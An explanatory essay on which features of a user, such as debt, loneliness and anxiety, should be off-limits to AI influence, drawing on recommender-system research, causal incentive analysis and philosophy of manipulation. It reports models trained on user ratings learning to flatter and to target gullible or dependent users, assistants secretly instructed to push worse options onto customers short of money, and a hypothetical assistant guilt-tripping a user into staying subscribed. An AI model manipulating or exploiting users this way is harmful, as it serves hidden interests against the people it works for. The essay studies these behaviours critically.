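# Which features of a human user should be off-limits to an AI's influence

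## How a feature of a user becomes a lever

Many AI systems learn from the behaviour of the people who use them. A recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or products a person sees, usually learns from clicks or viewing time. An assistant, which converses with users to advise them or act for them, often learns in part from their ratings of its answers. These responses are used to score the system, so anything about a person that affects their responses can also affect the score, including their mood, trust, biases, loneliness and values. Ethicists, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of these features should be off-limits, and about what "off-limits" would mean for software.

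Hardly anyone proposes to forbid all influence, since good recommendations and advice also change what people watch and believe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judged much of the influence of AI-generated content benign or even beneficial, and noted that researchers dispute how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate persuasion. A lever is a feature of a user that a system can act on or take into account to change what the user does or believes. A protected variable is a feature that a rule bars the system from acting on or taking into account in some specified way.

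Imagine a lonely user called Ruth, who moved to a new city last year and knows almost nobody there. She owes money on two credit cards and sleeps about five hours a night. In the evenings she watches a video feed trained to maximise watch time. She also has an AI assistant that can compare, order and pay for products. It is trained on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the company that runs it earns a commission on some of the products. Software like this is fairly ordinary. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are starting to put sponsored content into AI chats or deploy AI sales agents, and that AI agents can already buy products.

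### Why a reward signal pulls on the user

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its assistant by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The process doesn't record why a response scored well. If Ruth gives one thumbs-up because an answer was correct and another because it flattered her at one in the morning, the update treats both the same way.

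Feeds work on a similar principle. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the published code of the social network X backwards from the timeline users see. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and machine-learning models score each one by predicting how the user will engage with it. Most of what determines the ranking was not published, so outsiders cannot tell from the code which features of a user the predictions depend on.

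A system that only predicts tonight's click has little use for changing Ruth. A system trained to maximise reward over many steps can benefit from changing her, because a recommendation now can make her easier to please later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender of political content trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because content matching the induced views then succeeded more often. The simulation was small, and its users were designed to have preferences that could shift. It is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm will learn to change users' preferences when it can increase its reward that way, but it doesn't show how much scope a real platform gives it to do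 so.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a comparable test on assistants. They took a safety-trained model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users wanted approval for things like drug use or theft and rewarded the model for giving it. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users responsive to this treatment, and wrote into those users' backgrounds that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Without being told to look for dependent people, the model learned to recognise them from such cues and to behave well with almost everybody else. The raters were language models, which limits what the result shows about human ratings, but the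 argument requires only that a small minority of real people would rate this way, as Ruth might on a bad night.

A milder case involved real users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Small-scale tests before the launch had looked good because the people who tried the model liked it. But the model had been trained partly on user approval, so tests that also measured approval were unlikely to catch the fault.

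### Reading, working through, changing

Suppose a regulator or developer wants to make Ruth's debt, loneliness or anxiety off-limits to an AI. The rule "Do not use it" could mean at least three things.

Calling a feature off-limits could mean that the system must not read it. A system reads a feature when the feature's value affects what the system does. It could mean that the system must not work through the feature, that is, change it because doing so earns reward. Or it could mean that the system must not change the feature at all, whatever the reason. These three prohibitions overlap less than one might expect.

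A system can take account of a user's debt without changing it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants across 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when left alone, then secretly instructed the model to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight has to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Left alone, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. Under instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, although the customer's finances had not changed, and opened with "Considering how tight things are right now".

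To measure targeting, the researchers compared each message with a twin in which the customer stated the opposite, for instance that money was no issue. Among the nine open models they tested, disclosing money trouble raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more than stating the opposite did, and disclosing distress raised it by 6.7 points more. Twelve of the 15 models targeted money trouble, distress or both. But customers who wrote that they had nobody to talk things through with were no more likely to get an exploitative reply than customers with friends and family. When assistants did exploit this loneliness, their most common tactic was to offer themselves as someone to rely on. The researchers measured only what assistants wrote in reply to a single invented message, so it is unknown whether real customers would have complied.

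A ban on reading users' features would have stopped all of this, but it would also have stopped one of the better results in the same study. GPT-5.4-mini used a customer's statement of money trouble to push the hidden goal less often than it used the opposite statement, and in one exchange it advised a customer short of money against paying for the seat selection it had been told to sell. That reply depended on reading the customer's finances as much as the voucher pitch did. Similarly, *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025), which covers systems that adapt to a user's emotional state, mentions that a lonely person may be looking for supportive online communities. Ruth might well want her feed to detect her loneliness if it used that information to recommend such communities.

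It is also hard to prevent a system from reading a feature. Even with a field labelled "debt" deleted, the system can still infer Ruth's debt from her searches for payday loans, and her sleep patterns from the hour at which she opens the feed. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) proposes a feed that infers emotional states from scrolling time, video viewing and frequency of interaction, to help users recover from long spells of negative feeling. A developer with worse intentions could use the same inference.

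Anxiety is the reverse of the debt case. Ruth's feed may contain no measure of her anxiety or proxy for it. But if videos about layoffs and break-ins keep people watching, training will make the feed show more of them, and Ruth will grow more anxious. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the recommender never observes the user's underlying interests, but its recommendations change those interests, which affect later clicks. A ban on reading a feature would not prevent this kind of influence, because the system doesn't read the feature it changes.

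An AI can also change a feature of a user without working through it. When Ruth's assistant sells her an expensive mattress, her debt goes up. The commission doesn't depend on the debt, and a poorer Ruth is if anything a worse customer, so the added debt is a by-product. Her feed keeps her up until two, but someone watching her in her bedroom couldn't tell whether the lost sleep is a by-product too. It is if she watches no more when tired than when rested. But if tiredness helps keep her from putting the phone down, the feed gains watch time through her exhaustion.

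*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active users of X to a chronological feed or one selected by the platform for seven weeks. Switching to the platform's selection raised engagement and made political opinions more conservative, while the opposite switch had no comparable effect. As is often the case with field evidence, the experiment does not show whether the changed opinions produced any of the extra engagement or merely accompanied it.

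A ban on change would avoid that question, but it would forbid too much. If the feed shows Ruth a choir that meets two streets away and she joins it, the feed has changed how lonely she is. A developer who penalised every change in her would give the system an incentive to keep her lonely.

### Instrumental control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the difference between a means and a by-product with causal diagrams. The smallest useful diagram has three nodes, for the system's action, a feature of the user and the reward. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second.

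> action → user feature → reward
>
> action → reward

The lower line is the harmless route, in which the feed shows a video that suits Ruth and she watches it. In the upper line, the video alters her mood, which affects how long she watches. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a feature if changing that feature is a way to raise its reward. Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment in which Ruth sees the videos that the best available strategy would choose, but is in the mood that some different selection would have left her in. The incentive is present if her expected watch time would then differ, and this holds for every optimal strategy. They also proved that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the action through the feature to the reward. They suggest emotion as an example, since a recommender may be able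 to predict an emotional user's clicks more easily, and so gain by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

The path test is convenient because it requires neither access to the system's inner workings nor a theory of what the designers intended. But it has limits that matter for Ruth. It shows that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. It ignores by-products by design, so the mattress debt passes. The voucher pitch also passes if the protected variable is the customer's debt. Debt affects what the assistant writes and how likely the customer is to agree, but no arrow runs from the assistant's message to the debt and on to the sale. The message instead leads to the sale by changing the customer's belief about whether the voucher is the prudent choice for someone short of money. A developer who protected debt against use as a means, but left beliefs unprotected, would have prevented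 neither the mattress debt nor the voucher pitch.

A developer can also draw the diagram wrongly. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram would then have no arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward, and the recommender would have no incentive to change them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) casts doubt on this fix. Developers commonly fit such a model to past user data, so if people had reacted differently to recommended content, the model's predictions would have been different. How people react to content therefore still affects the reward through the training data, and the simple diagram has no arrow for this effect.

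### Delicate state

Even a correct diagram does not settle which features to protect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced the term "delicate state" for the parts of the world that need protection, along with a training method that ignores any reward that comes through them. A state is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). The paper's example is a person's political beliefs.

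They list several reasons a state can be subtle. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or designers may be unable to write the ranking down. The system may be able to tamper with the reward. The law may forbid rewarding the outcome, as with the market price of an asset, or designers may want to leave the matter to some other system. Ruth's values fit the first description well, since it is hard to say which preferences a video company should cultivate in her. Her debt fits it badly, because less debt is better for her on almost any view and a programmer could write that down in a line. By this definition her debt is arguably not delicate, although money trouble was the disclosure that the open models in Jiang and colleagues' tests exploited most.

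Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many competing influences. That reasoning is less reassuring for someone who sleeps five hours a night and has no one to discuss their views with.

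Farquhar and colleagues called the choice of which states are delicate "a complicated ethical decision" and did not pursue it further. Ethics and law offer several ways to make that decision, most of them developed for human persuaders, and each would protect something different in Ruth.

Some theories of manipulation protect a person's rational agency, meaning her capacity to form beliefs and make choices in response to reasons, from influence that bypasses it. Other theories protect her from anyone who profits from a bias or a mistake, even one she would have made without help. The legal doctrine of undue influence lets a person undo a transaction that someone obtained by abusing their trust or dependence, so it protects Ruth's reliance on her assistant. Legislators have often preferred to list particular techniques, vulnerable groups and kinds of personal data. Other work focuses on what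 Ruth values, and on systems that leave her wanting things she did not want before. Some philosophers doubt that the choice of feature matters much, and would ask instead whether the assistant was serving Ruth's interests or somebody else's.

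## Influence that bypasses the user's reasoning

To protect Ruth's rational agency, an AI may change what she believes or does only through her own capacity to weigh reasons. It may recommend a mattress by telling her something she can consider and reject, such as a price or a fact about back pain, but not by means that would work without her judgement. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, listed what this capacity includes: revising beliefs by the ordinary rules of logic, comparing options against one's own values, adjusting both in light of new information, and acting on the result. He drew up the list to attack the view that manipulation always threatens rationality, which he took to be dominant among philosophers who write about manipulation.

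### Why reasons might matter so much

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes, it seems reasonable to think that it must work by means that don't engage reason. There is also a moral argument for this view. If someone offers Ruth a bad reason, she may notice and refuse, so what she does depends at least partly on whether it makes sense for her. Someone who gets the same result by other means removes that check. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom Gorin quotes, complained that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects her remark with Kant's demand that we treat people as rational agents and never as mere things.

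*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that people who aren't persuaded by Kant can reach a similar rule by considering welfare. Ruth will have to live with the mattress, and she probably knows things about her life that the company does not. She may know that her old mattress is fine and that she sleeps badly because of her phone. An influence that displaces her judgement keeps her from using that knowledge.

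The view also explains a difference that a list of protected features leaves puzzling. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the voucher pitch and the seat advice both drew on a customer's money trouble. But the seat advice gave the customer a true reason not to buy, while the voucher pitch presented a shortage of money as a reason to take the smaller sum.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) extends the argument to social media feeds. It argues that their algorithms often make users act for "nonreasons", may wear down the capacities people need to recognise real reasons, and invite people to act for reasons cut off from their wider commitments. The last point fits Ruth best. Each video may be funny, which is a good reason to watch it, but at one in the morning she may still have no reason to watch that fits with wanting to be awake for work.

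The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is benign. Her main example is courtship. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests, that a person who chooses on false information is less able to achieve her ends, even if the choice is her own. They can also say that the manipulation people would welcome in courtship is not the wrongful kind. This second answer is reasonable when both people understand the conventions of dating, but it would need further argument to cover a content feed.

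### Three things "bypass" might mean

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation. The usual examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, though popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of both. Banning only this kind of influence would permit guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting, because people subjected to them still deliberate. But if every non-rational influence counted as a bypass, dressing up for a job interview would be wrong.

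*An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the main attempts to define manipulation and raises the suspicion that no definition can capture it. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has more practical advice for someone who has to write a rule. She suggests isolating the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. People who complain that an influence bypassed the user's reasoning might mean that the user was unaware of it, that it would have worked just as well if the reasons had been bad, or that it would have failed if somebody had disclosed it.

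An influence can be hidden from the user, depend on being hidden, or work regardless of the merits of what it promotes, and these features don't always occur together. Suppose Ruth's assistant shortens its sentences after midnight because tired people find short sentences easier. She doesn't know this, but telling her would change nothing. Suppose it also puts products that pay a commission at the top of its lists. She doesn't know this either, and if she did, she would scroll past them. Alan Strudler describes manipulation as a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain", which fits the lists but not the short sentences. Autoplay raises a different problem. Ruth knows that the next video starts by itself, so there is nothing to disclose, but it starts whether or not it is any good.

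### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account of manipulation as hidden influence. It compares two cases about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can weigh it or resist it, so if she drinks, the decision is hers, though perhaps a poor one. In the second, different friends want her to stay sober, as she does herself, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, because the friends covertly steered a decision she took to be her own.

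The articles in that case could be true and her reasoning could be sound. The account therefore protects her awareness, which is slightly different from her reasoning. Susser and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, writing that the issue for them is "not rationality but awareness".

It is hard to say how much about an influence must be disclosed. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, asked whether a government that orders graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues replied that people can act competently without knowing everything that shapes their decisions, because they can rely on certain assumptions. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can tell why it is there and roughly how it is meant to work. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the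 smoker's assumption about their purpose would be false and the influence would count as hidden.

This reply also helps with habit and trust, which seem to be a problem for any view that prizes reasoning. Ruth reorders the same coffee every month without thinking, and takes the assistant's word about phone chargers. Shopping would be impractical if legitimate influence had to prompt fresh deliberation each time. But her habits assume that the coffee hasn't changed and that the assistant ranks chargers by quality. As long as both assumptions hold, she loses nothing by not deliberating. A commission on chargers would make the second assumption false, even if her habits stayed the same. If she would keep relying on the assistant even after learning of the commission, that is a different problem, closer to what the law calls undue influence.

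### A guilt trip in plain sight

Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel very guilty, and she cancels. Barnhill devised this example, and Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, used it against the hidden-influence account, since Janice can see what Mike is doing. Similarly, if Ruth tried to cancel her subscription to an AI assistant and it wrote that it would miss their evenings together, she would probably recognise the tactic but might stay subscribed anyway.

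Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. On their view, if Mike openly guilt-trips Janice and she can't resist, he has coerced her. If she could have resisted but didn't, she was moved by bad reasons. This is a defensible way to define manipulation, but it leaves out a lot as a guide to what an assistant may do, because anyone who set out to protect rational agency was presumably worried about people being moved by bad reasons that somebody else chose for their effect.

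Klenk also objected that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman's flattery stops being manipulation once the customer sees through it. Users would then seem to have a duty to be vigilant, and regulators would seem able to deal with the problem by educating them. Susser and colleagues can largely answer this. They reserve the word "manipulation" for attempts that succeed, but they criticize manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. One alert customer doesn't change that expectation. This standard would also suit regulators, since nobody can check what each of a million users noticed. But it doesn't cover Janice's case, because Mike's strategy never depended on being hidden.

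### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own account focuses on how the influencer chose the method. By his definition, someone acts manipulatively when they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something through some method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. He explains this disregard to mean that the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed those reasons. In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced the word "carelessness" with "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators are schemers.

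On this account, a message manipulates Ruth if it wasn't meant to show her a reason to buy the mattress, even if she has one. A father who gets a small child into a coat by making a game of it is therefore manipulating the child, even though the child has every reason to wear one. Much ordinary selling is manipulation too. Klenk accepts this because he treats manipulation as a neutral description and leaves the question of which cases are wrong to a further argument. So a developer could not use carelessness alone to decide what to forbid.

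Klenk counts Janice's case as careless influence, but the case is less clear than he allows. As Barnhill describes it, Mike thinks it appropriate for Janice to feel guilty about worrying her parents, so he may well believe he is showing her a reason. An assistant's line about missed evenings has no such defence if training favoured the line because it kept people subscribed.

### Manipulators who offer good reasons

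Gorin's examples were meant to be harder for the reasoning view to explain than any guilt trip. In one, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. So that you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, making true claims that are easy to check, and criticising people who lie. Then he has to leave the country before he can tell it. In another, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for whichever policies are popular, wins, and starts cutting emissions in ways that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been the right ones. The voters reasoned well and you had good grounds for trusting the man, yet he and the candidate both seem to have been manipulating people.

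Gorin arrived at these cases by reversing Mills's remark. If manipulators care only about which reasons work, they will offer good reasons whenever those work better. Massimo Renzo has since proposed that manipulators exploit people's rational faculties to make them fall short, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This account fits the voucher pitch well, but it does not obviously fit the patient liar, whose listener did not fall short.

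A defender of the reasoning view could say that the liar wronged nobody until he lied. That is harder to defend in the case of software. Ruth's assistant might give her excellent advice for a year because doing so brings ratings and repeat business, and then recommend the mattress. The year of good advice seems to be part of what was wrong.

The better response is to concede that Gorin has refuted every version of the view based only on how well the target is thinking, and to point out that the other versions survive. The liar's plan would fail if he disclosed it. He would also have used flattery if it built trust faster, which makes him careless in Klenk's sense. But the concession creates a practical problem, because an auditor could read all his advice and find nothing wrong with it.

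### Fear that fits the danger

Frightening people often bypasses their reasoning. Gorin describes officials who scare the public through a compliant press before introducing a security bill, so that people give safety more weight than it deserves. But fear can also match the danger. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking or texting while driving may contain no new information and still not seem manipulative. Ruth has known for months that she makes only the minimum payment on her cards. A chart showing how many years the debt would last at that rate might alarm her, but it might also be the first thing to make her give that fact its proper weight.

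The natural response is to count fitting emotions as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that we would still have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative. That is true, but the question has become easier. Robert Noggle held that an emotion falls short of its ideal when it is inappropriate to the situation, and for debt or lung disease, people can measure the situation. They can check whether the chart alarms people who owe $20,000 much more than people who owe $200. If it alarms both groups equally, their alarm isn't responding to how much they owe.

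Other fears have no such scale, so nobody could say how much doubt would be right in a case like Zaire's. Zaire, one of Klenk's examples, is a marketing expert who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway.

### Measuring the effect of disclosure

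Strudler's condition "only because the person is unaware" can be tested fairly directly. Researchers could show some users a message, show others the same message with a plain statement of how and why the system chose it, and measure how much of the message's effect remains.

Suppose 10% of users buy a mattress in a given month without any recommendation, and 22% buy when the assistant recommends one. When the recommendation comes with a note that the company earns a commission on the product and ranked it first for that reason, 13% buy. The recommendation adds 12 percentage points when users don't know about the commission and 3 when they do.

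> drop on disclosure = (22 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 9 points

Three quarters of the effect depended on users not knowing how the assistant was influencing them. Another assistant might recommend the same mattress after an honest comparison and also get 22% of users to buy it. If 21% still buy it after reading how the assistant made the comparison, the drop is 1 percentage point.

A guilt trip would pass this test, because Janice already knew what Mike was doing and telling her would have changed little. The same goes for Zaire and her advertisements. The test could also give false alarms, since a disclosure that sounds sinister can put people off good advice. If a clinic told patients it had worded its reminders to raise attendance, a few might be irritated enough to stay away. Giving another group an equally official notice that contained no real information would help show how much of the drop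 in attendance comes from simply getting a notice.

Sunstein's question also applies here, because somebody has to decide what to disclose. The disclosure could cover the commission, the user data behind the recommendation or the psychology of ranked lists, and each might produce quite a different drop. A company that wrote its own disclosures would have an incentive to choose the dullest. Researchers face the same choice in experiments on real people, which are discussed later with the evidence on AI persuasion.

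### Comparing sound and unsound arguments

Researchers can test whether an influence would work as well with bad reasons by writing pairs of arguments for the same conclusion. The arguments in each pair would be alike in length, tone and confidence, but only one would be sound. If the conclusion is that the user should take out a loan to pay off credit cards, the sound argument might cite an interest saving larger than the loan's fee, while the unsound one would cite a saving no larger than the fee.

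The numbers are again invented. Without an argument, 30% of users would take the loan. After the assistant makes the sound argument, 50% would, and after the unsound one, 46% would. The sound argument therefore adds 20 points and the unsound one adds 16, so most of the effect doesn't depend on whether the argument is sound.

The assistant might not have caused that, since many people can't work out a loan fee. To check, the researchers could give other users the same two arguments as bare text. Suppose the text versions have effects of 20 and 10 points.

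> gap between sound and unsound, from the assistant: 20 − 16 = 4 points
>
> gap between sound and unsound, as bare text: 20 − 10 = 10 points

The assistant's delivery has made people worse at telling a good argument from a bad one, by 6 points.

Gorin's patient liar would do very well on this test. He uses sound arguments because unsound ones would lose your trust, so the gap between them would be wide. An assistant that gave three sound reasons for buying a mattress and left out two sound reasons against it would also do well. The test also requires someone to decide which arguments are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the kinds that manipulation might interfere with, and these can conflict. For example, an argument may be excellent given what Ruth believes but worthless in fact because one of her beliefs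 is false.

Feeds are also difficult because they seldom argue for anything. The nearest equivalent would be to replace some of Ruth's videos with ones that similar users later said were a waste of time, and see whether she watches less.

Using both tests would catch more than using either alone. The plea about missed evenings would still work if disclosed, but it would probably work about as well on users with no good reason to stay as on users with one. The liar's advice is sound, but it would stop building trust once he explained its purpose. A salesman who would say anything, admits it, and happens to be selling a good mattress would pass both tests. He is manipulative by Klenk's definition, but it isn't clear that people need protection from him.

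### Whether software can be careless

Klenk's definition involves aiming and disregarding. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden, because people expect unseen causes in their lives but not unseen meddling. It is unclear whether a feed can aim, disregard or intend anything. If nobody at the company meant to conceal anything, the feed's effect on Ruth is not manipulation on the hidden-influence account, however strong it is.

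Klenk came to think that manipulation doesn't require intentions. His blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (Cardiff University, 2024) describes a designer who wants only a "good" website and lets automated tests choose the version that works best on visitors. The tests may select an exploitative design that nobody intended. In another post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), he proposed asking whether an influence is accidental. YouTube's recommender has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but its influence on viewing time isn't accidental, because the system's purpose is to increase engagement.

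This seems right, and it improves on Klenk's earlier view. In 2021 he saw an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulation, since most machines could not understand causality, let alone what a reason is. Current models can discuss causes and reasons at length, so comprehension is no longer the main issue. A model may be able to explain why Ruth doesn't need a mattress, even though its training gave no weight to whether it ever did so.

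Carelessness can then be a property of the process that selects a message, which doesn't require the software to have a state of mind. The test is whether the process would have selected the same message if it had shown the user no reason. The airline assistant's switch from refund to voucher is a very direct sign of indifference, since only its instructions had changed.

By this standard, though, nearly every system trained purely on clicks or ratings is careless, including some that give people excellent advice. A developer could try to fix this by rewarding messages for revealing reasons, or for doing well on the two tests, but training would then favour whatever satisfied the score. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about how to motivate AI systems, expresses hope for a notion of manipulation that is robust to specification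 gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. The disclosure test is not robust to this, because a system trained to keep its drop on disclosure near zero could do so either by giving people good reasons or by learning to do what Mike did.

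## Influence that exploits biases and mistakes

Janice knew what her father was doing when he made her feel guilty about New York, so secrecy doesn't explain what was wrong with it. A simpler complaint is that he led her into a mistake, because a holiday doesn't warrant that much guilt. The philosopher Robert Noggle built a theory of manipulation on this idea in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The ideal for desires is roughly that people want what they think they have reason to want.

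An assistant that earns a commission on mattresses could lead Ruth into any of these mistakes. It could tell her that a mattress cures insomnia, or frighten her about back pain she is unlikely to get. It could spend three paragraphs on cooling gel and half a sentence on the price. Or it could keep mentioning a one-night discount until she wanted a mattress she thinks she shouldn't buy.

### Fitting emotions, and pressure

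Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule often gives the listener no new facts, but asks them to imagine being on the receiving end and relies on the feelings that follow. A strict ban on bypassing reason would rule this out. The mistake view permits it if the sympathy fits the harm, and permits the chart of Ruth's credit-card debt on the same condition. Guilt can also be fitting, and the encyclopedia suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative.

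The view can also deal with Gorin's patient liar, whose listener reasoned well but still acquired the false belief that the liar was honest.

Peer pressure and emotional blackmail are harder to explain, because they need not involve trickery. If a friend threatens to sulk, the target may be right to expect the sulking and to dread it. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle looks for what nagging, flattery, gaslighting and emotional blackmail have in common. He still argues that the manipulator gets someone to make a mistake, but in his later work he counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake too. Janice might still think the trip is safe and worth taking, and cancel only because she can't face another weekend like the last one.

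This wider version suits feeds better than the original. When the next video starts at one in the morning, Ruth knows she should stop watching and has no false beliefs about sleep.

### Whose standard makes it a mistake

Suppose an astrologer sincerely believes that the planets make Thursday dangerous, and frightens a client into cancelling a flight. Whether he manipulated the client depends on whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. Noggle's original account used the influencer's own standard, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls it influencer-centered. By that standard, the astrologer did not manipulate the client, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the client's fear is a mistake whatever the astrologer thinks. Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

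The influencer's standard seems useless for software, since it is unclear whether a feed has any view about what Ruth ought to feel. Jiang and colleagues' airline test suggests a substitute standard, the answer the model gives when it has nothing to sell. When the model promoted the voucher, it steered the customer away from that answer. A developer could look for such departures without deciding what each customer should do. The method fails if training on commissions has already changed the answer used for comparison.

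An objective standard for what counts as a mistake works when the answer can be calculated, as with a loan fee. It works much less well for attention, because nobody can say how much thought a mattress warranty deserves.

A developer could instead use the user's own standard and ask Ruth what she wants. This respects her more than the other standards do, and it doesn't let a company decide which of her feelings are appropriate. But her answer can depend on when and how someone asks.

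### What a bias does to a choice

*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes cognitive biases as mental shortcuts that make people depart from rational choice in systematic ways. A company can therefore predict these departures, and a system trained on clicks can learn to exploit them even if nobody has identified them. Defaults, anchoring, social proof and present bias are probably the most relevant to feeds and assistants.

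A default is what happens if the user does nothing. Suppose 60% of users leave autoplay on when that is the default, and 20% turn it on when the default is off.

> effect of the default = 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points

If no one picks a setting just to defy the default, 20 of every 100 users would have autoplay on and 40 would have it off, whichever default the company chose. The other 40 would have whatever the default was.

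That figure measures the company's power over the outcome, but it doesn't show that anybody made a mistake. To find out, the company could make a third group choose, with neither setting selected in advance. If 25% of them chose autoplay, only about 5 of the 40 movable users seem to want it, and turning it on by default would have given the other 35 something they wouldn't have picked. If 55% chose it, turning it off by default would have been worse.

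Anchoring pulls a person's estimate towards a number they have just seen. If the assistant first shows Ruth a $3,000 mattress, a $1,400 one can look moderately priced to her, even though she had meant to spend $600. Social proof makes an option more attractive because other people appear to have chosen it. "Bought by 4,000 people this week" may persuade her even if most of them bought it because they saw a similar line.

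Present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In a standard economic model, a person multiplies the value of everything later by a number below one, here 0.5. Say that another hour of videos at midnight is worth 6 to Ruth while she watches, and that the lost sleep costs her 10 the next day. At dinner both are still in the future:

> at dinner: 0.5 × 6 = 3 for watching, 0.5 × 10 = 5 against
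>
> at midnight: 6 for watching, 0.5 × 10 = 5 against

At dinner, Ruth plans to stop using the feed at midnight, but at midnight she carries on, even though she has learned nothing new in between. A developer who wants to follow Ruth's own standard has to choose between her plan and her midnight behavior. The plan has the better claim if she agrees with it again the next morning, but a feed that learns only from her midnight clicks won't record that agreement.

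### Why nobody can ban every such effect

No developer could obey a rule against influencing choices through how options are presented. If an assistant lists two mattresses, one of them comes first. Even the group that had to choose about autoplay saw two buttons in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the figures mean the same thing. A surgeon has to use one of these figures, or say one before the other.

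The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level. If it puts fruit there, customers may eat better, and anyone who wants cake can still reach for it. Thaler and Sunstein also said that nudges should leave people better off by their own judgement, which a list of mattresses ranked by commission may not do.

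Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't excuse every use of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes the opportunity to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just before it closes, which he could have avoided.

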